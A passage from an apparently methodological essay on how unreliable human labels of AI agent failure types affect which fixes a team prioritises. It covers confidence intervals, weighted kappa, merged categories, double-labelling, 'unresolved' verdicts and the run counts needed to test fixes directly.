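However, the team has to estimate those rates from runs an expert has labelled. Suppose the expert finds 40 true A failures and the annotator has called 12 of them B. The estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 44%. The corrected count for A could then be anywhere from 32 to 52, which doesn't settle whether A or B is more common. Settling it would take about 500 true A failures, which is about 250 hours of reading at half an hour each. That is far too much work to save 3 failures in 100, unless the system runs at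 very large scale. Grimmer and colleagues also give a method for calculating bounds from the annotators' agreement alone, but it assumes that whenever two annotators agree, they are right.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

The ATLAS.ti manual, which summarises Krippendorff's textbook, says that the choice of cut-off always depends on how valid the results need to be. An analysis that could endanger someone's life needs a stricter cut-off. By that reasoning, labels that guide changes to an agent that drafts meeting notes can be less reliable than labels for one that orders medicines.

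But a stricter cut-off still treats all mistakes alike. Reidsma and Carletta quote Krippendorff's more useful advice to test reliability for the "distinctions that matter" and to experiment with how unreliable data would affect the conclusions. A developer can run that experiment in a spreadsheet by entering the confusions between categories they suspect and checking whether the decision changes.

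The distinction between A and B may not matter. Suppose the developer replaces the agents' free-text error reports with a form that has a mandatory field for the required input format. The agent can no longer withhold the format, and the supervisor no longer has to ask for it. If this removes 60% of each type, it prevents 45 failures regardless of how the annotator divides the total between A and B.

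Weighted kappa builds such judgements into the score:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement × weight) / (expected disagreement × weight)

The top and bottom are each summed over all pairs of different labels, and the weight measures how serious it is to confuse that pair. Suppose confusing A or B with C has a weight of 1. If confusing A with B also has a weight of 1, the annotator's score is the unweighted 0.76. With a weight of 0.1 the score rises to 0.96, with 0 it is a perfect 1, and with 10 it falls to 0.52. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should choose the weights before seeing the result and publish them too.

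An estimate of the time lost to wrong labels is often easier to use. If labeling an A failure as B wastes two hours and the opposite mistake wastes one, the annotator's mistakes waste 27.5 hours per 100 failures. A team can compare that with the time needed to produce better labels.

### Working with imperfect labels

The easiest improvement is to merge categories that share a fix. Jarmak cites a 2026 taxonomy by Raj and colleagues that organises 41 failure modes partly by the component where the repair is made, which would make such merges easier to spot. Reidsma and Carletta point out that if someone uses only the merged categories, only disagreement between those categories matters. Krippendorff notes that alpha can measure how much a merge raises or lowers reliability.

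But a merged count can hide the fact that a fix works on only one of the types. If the new form removes 90% of A failures and 10% of B failures, the combined count falls from 75 to 35.5. The team sees a drop of more than half and may not notice that nearly all the remaining failures are B. Keeping the separate A and B labels as well as the merged one avoids some of this problem, but the annotator tends to confuse A and B.

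A team can also have two people label each run and keep both labels. If two annotators with the error rates in the example independently choose B, B is correct 89% of the time, compared with 72% when a single annotator chooses it. The team can then reread the failures on which the two disagree, about 23 per 100. Jarmak treats repeated disputes as evidence about the taxonomy, since its definitions may depend on something the trace doesn't record, and advises keeping the original labels when the definitions change. In and colleagues rank the steps in a run by how many experts marked them, so that a developer can start with those that everyone considered wrong.

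Recording disagreements takes a lot of expert time. Using three experts instead of one added about 230 hours for the 289 runs in MP-Bench. Double-labelling only a sample takes less time and still shows which categories labellers disagree on. Ranking by consensus can also place a step too low when only one expert marked it, since that expert may have noticed something the others missed.

Annotators should also be able to answer "unresolved". Jarmak recommends this verdict when the evidence fits several causes, along with a note of what missing observation would have decided between them. The team can then add that observation to its logs.

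But letting annotators mark cases "unresolved" doesn't correct the ranking. If the annotator marks every doubtful case unresolved instead of mislabelling it, the counts become 28 for A, 31.5 for B and 25 for C, with 15.5 unresolved. Every label is now correct, but B still comes first because most of the unresolved failures are A. The team does at least know that the order of A and B is uncertain, since the unresolved failures could belong to either. Annotators may also use the option too rarely, as did the models that labelled tutoring dialogues for Cohn and colleagues.

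If the possible fixes take little work, the team may not need to rank the failure types. It can try the fixes and count how many tasks succeed, which takes runs instead of reading time. If the failure rate is 10%, the fix for A would lower it to 7.6%, and detecting that difference four times out of five takes about 2,200 runs of each version. Making both fixes at once would lower the rate to 5.5%, which takes only about 550 runs of each version to detect, but the team wouldn't know which fix had helped, or whether one had done harm that the other offset.

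The team can't practically test which of the two fixes is better, because distinguishing a failure rate of 7.6% from one of 7.9% would take about 125,000 runs of each version. Testing is also a poor substitute for labels when a fix takes a long time to build. If the choice is between two redesigns that would each take a month, a second reading of all 100 failures would take 50 hours, much less time than building both redesigns to test them.
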